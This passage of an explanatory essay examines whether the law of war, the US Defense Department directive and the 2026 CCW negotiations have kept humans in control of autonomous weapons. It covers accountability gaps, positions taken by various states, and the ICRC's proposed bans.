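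The selection of cases is also a problem. Writers on autonomous weapons keep citing Patriot because two disasters led to investigations, which is also why we know when its policies changed. Other systems may have moved from semi-automatic to automatic mode over several uneventful years without anyone writing about it. Dozens of countries have automatic air defences, but very few have a detailed public record of what they allowed those systems to do.

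Ukraine could provide a much better test if its army released records showing, for each month and each part of the front, how many drones pilots launched, how many had onboard guidance, how often pilots used it and how heavy the jamming was. If jamming drives autonomy, units in the most heavily jammed areas should have adopted guidance first, and those with plenty of fibre-optic drones should have adopted it later. If a shortage of pilots drives it, the units that had lost the most people should have adopted it first. If all units adopted it at about the same rate, regardless of jamming or losses, the likelier explanation is that the modules had become cheap and good enough to buy.

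## Have laws and military policies kept humans in control?

Laws and policies have made people answerable for the weapons they launch but have seldom required a person to choose each target. The law of war limits what an attack may do. American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement and leaves commanders to decide how much that is. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years writing an international text on autonomous weapons, and that text may or may not be binding.

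### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, comes mostly from treaties such as the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but they accept that its basic principles bind them as customary law.

The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and forbids them to use a weapon that they cannot direct at such targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

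These duties fall on people, but none specifies who or what must select each target. The ICRC accepted this at the UN experts' final session in Geneva, in late August and early September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate said the law does not necessarily demand "direct human control over a weapon system itself". The ICRC holds that people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

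The duty to call off an attack applies only when a mistake "becomes apparent". If a drone has no radio link, there may be nobody watching who could notice the mistake, so the duty may not require a weapon that someone can stop. The law clearly forbids a commander to ignore a warning that civilians have returned, but it is less clear whether it also forbids a weapon that can't receive the warning.

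The protocol also does not limit how long one attack can last or how much ground it can cover. A commander could treat a two-hour search for trucks as a single attack and judge it once, at launch. Under the ICRC's interpretation, that judgement still has to cover every possible strike.

States that have joined the protocol must also review new weapons for legality under its Article 36, from which the campaign group took its name. States run their own reviews and rarely publish them.

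### Who answers for a particular death?

A war crime normally requires a guilty mind. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. The accused must generally have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

The hypothetical drones mislabel 5 per cent of civilian vans as military trucks. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance that the drones attack at least one van is about 99 per cent in an area with 90 vans (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) and about 40 per cent in an area with 10 vans (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In the first area, a commander who knew these figures would be practically certain that the drones would attack civilians, and a court could treat that as knowledge. If a driver died in the second area, the commander would have known only that there was a 40 per cent risk of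 attacking someone.

Taking that risk might be reckless, but courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in 2003, when it convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The Rome Statute's general rule seems to require more. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to stop their subordinates' crimes, but that rule doesn't cover a drone's actions, because a drone can't commit a crime. The programmers may have known the error rate but nothing about the vans.

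According to ThePrint, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN experts' group, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close this supposed gap, because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

Opponents of new rules conclude instead that if only people and states have obligations, a person or a state is always responsible for the weapon. Michael Schmitt makes this kind of argument about the operator who releases an unsuitable weapon among civilians. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a commander who used an autonomous weapon knew who would die, just as with an officer who shells a market. A state that breaks the law of war owes compensation for what its armed forces did, even if no one is guilty of a crime.

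This reply works for careless launches, and I find it hard to see how a machine could ever excuse one.

 

Legal accountability works less well when a commander makes a reasonable mistake. If the commander searched the area properly and chose a quiet hour, but people were killed by bad luck, there may be no crime or breach of the law, and so no compensation due. The same is true when a soldier makes a reasonable mistake with a rifle, but one reasonable decision can cause more such deaths when the weapon is autonomous.

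Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee accountability either. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, and nine months later the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who studies an area, understands the weapon and then releases it may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

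The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials before development begins and again before the weapon enters service. They must satisfy themselves, among other things, that realistic tests support the design and that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish its attack within the limits its operators set. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

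Several kinds of weapon don't need this review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which would include most drones with terminal guidance
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people
- since 2023, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal force, such as jamming, against equipment

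The exemption for defensive weapons covers how crews use Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. An aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a crew on board, so the directive exempts the kind of system that killed three airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to meet the general requirement for human judgement and pass legal review and testing.

The Pentagon seems not to publish a list of weapons that have gone through the senior review, so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped one. Lundgren and Wood still quoted the directive's 2023 text in 2026, but pressure to adopt AI quickly has grown. ARI reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a series of memos, called for the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed". A secretary can also rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

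ARI therefore wants Congress to require by law that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to urgent defence. ARI argues that Congress should act soon, because once a weapon is in service, people argue for keeping it and armies come to depend on it.

The five-second rule would be easy to meet in many attacks, since an FPV drone flying at 25 metres per second covers only 125 metres in that time. It would give an attentive operator time to stop an obvious mistake, but it would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a wrong symbol on the screen and nothing to compare it with.

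Companies have also tried to set limits. Anthropic wanted to keep its AI, Claude, out of fully autonomous weapons, among other uses, but the Pentagon refused to accept these restrictions in a contract. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March 2026. Despite the dispute, the military reportedly used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. Such restrictions also cover only some autonomous weapons, since a drone needs only a small vision program and a cheap computer to recognise trucks, not a large commercial language model.

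### Ukraine, Russia, China, Israel and Britain

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ban is an internal rule, but then the ministry could drop it quietly. The officials' talks with companies about relaxing the ban, and the reported tests in Crimea, suggest that the ministry might do so.

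Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. His claim is too broad, since it does not apply to the pilot of a fibre-optic drone.

Russia holds that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Such a rule would be hard for a state to break, because the state would define it. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that the weapons could even reduce harm, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

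In a much shorter statement at the same meeting, China supported developing rules by consensus but did not say how much control people should keep.

Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because it could suggest that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The British delegate similarly treated human control as one part of a broader set of controls that also includes the governance of the weapon itself. Both governments have adopted as policy a version of the argument that human control can move to the period before launch.

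### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

States agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, met informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate repeated in United Nations (2025). This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft.

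Support for a treaty grew while the experts worked. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. By then, seven countries wanted 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, while Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

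The CCW's Review Conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Halfway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

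Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the last night, at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The meeting was closed and Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the final wording fits his account.

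Other states joined Russia in weakening the text. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel among the opponents. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

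### What happened to "human control" in the text

The wording on control had been getting weaker for two years. In November 2024 the experts' draft included a ban on using autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. By January 2026 the draft contained duties to maintain such control but no clear ban on weapons that lacked it, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

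The report that the experts adopted on 4 September requires "control and human judgment", a new word order that separates "human" from "control". Portugal insisted that control must be human by nature. Greece accepted the change because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control, and France reads the adopted report the same way. Italy's delegate said people can exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh had worried that "indirectly" could reduce people to a remote or procedural role.

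Singapore gave the best practical reason for a looser text. One proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. That is true of Phalanx, but a person has plenty of time to intervene when a munition searches a road for two hours, if the communications link works. The experts could have written an exception for urgent defence, as the US directive does, instead of loosening the rule for all weapons.

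Other provisions were dropped in the final week. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. France said several subjects still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on weapons changing their own mission parameters. Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

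The definition ended up stronger than the wording on control. According to the UN transcript, In den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on its main purpose. A loitering munition that could select its own targets would therefore count even if its makers sold it for use with an operator. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. Setting a weapon to attack any radar of a certain type does not exclude it from the definition.

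The definition may be too broad. It covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that a network's sensors and analytical software might now count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to include them in legal reviews. But In den Bosch thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

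### Two rules that the ICRC wants to add

Much of the draft repeats existing law. The December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS, for example, prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which the law already forbids with any weapon. In August 2026, the ICRC proposed two additions that would go further.

One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The ban would cover a gun turret that fires at intruders by itself, and the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar if their software targeted soldiers. It would not cover a weapon that targets tanks or aircraft, even with people inside.

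The other restriction would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Militaries could keep using Phalanx and Harpy as before. A drone could not search by itself for civilian trucks that an army had borrowed. Such trucks, like the bus in the ICRC's example, may return to civilian use. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but states removed it.

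### Have rules changed any weapons?

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits mines that explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty led some countries to alter their Claymore mines, which throw steel balls in one direction and can be fired by hand or by a tripwire. Because the treaty allows only firing by hand, these countries stopped their Claymores from working with tripwires, so a soldier has to fire them.

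The treaty also shows how such rules can fail. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, citing the threat from Russia, decided to leave because they thought they might need the weapon.

Military policies have had similar strengths and weaknesses. The US Army's 1984 guidance kept Patriot crews out of automatic mode, but only until they faced Scud missiles in 1991.

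A country can define autonomous weapons so strictly that renouncing them changes nothing in practice. Under its 2017 definition, Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up its Phalanx guns or changing how crews used them.

### Would a treaty help?

Opponents of new rules are right that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. India adds that new rules should not stigmatise a technology or hold back legitimate research, and the United States wants more time to work out how existing law applies. Türkiye does not want the experts' work to lead to a binding treaty.

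States don't agree on what the existing principles require. One afternoon in Geneva, the ICRC described the draft's practical measures, such as limits on area and duration, as a minimum that every user must meet, while Canada said they were neither obligations nor cumulative. The exchange supports Austria's argument that national interpretations will multiply without a treaty.

A treaty like the current draft would settle less than its supporters hope because, as the ICRC itself notes, its measures set no maximum area or time. The commander in the van example would still have to decide whether a search of 15 minutes or two hours was acceptable. A ban on targeting people would be much clearer but hard to enforce, because wreckage may not show whether a weapon was banned. The ban could still affect what companies advertise and what armies train with, as the mine treaty did among the countries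 that joined.

Supporters could also leave the CCW and write a treaty without the states that block it. Reaching Critical Will notes that states refused to settle for partial rules on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and negotiated a treaty on each elsewhere. Løvold thinks serious supporters now have to do the same. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that a separate process would divide states further. A treaty of willing states could include the ICRC's two rules, but Russia and the United States could stay out of it. They would take part in negotiations inside the CCW, where either could veto the result in 2028.
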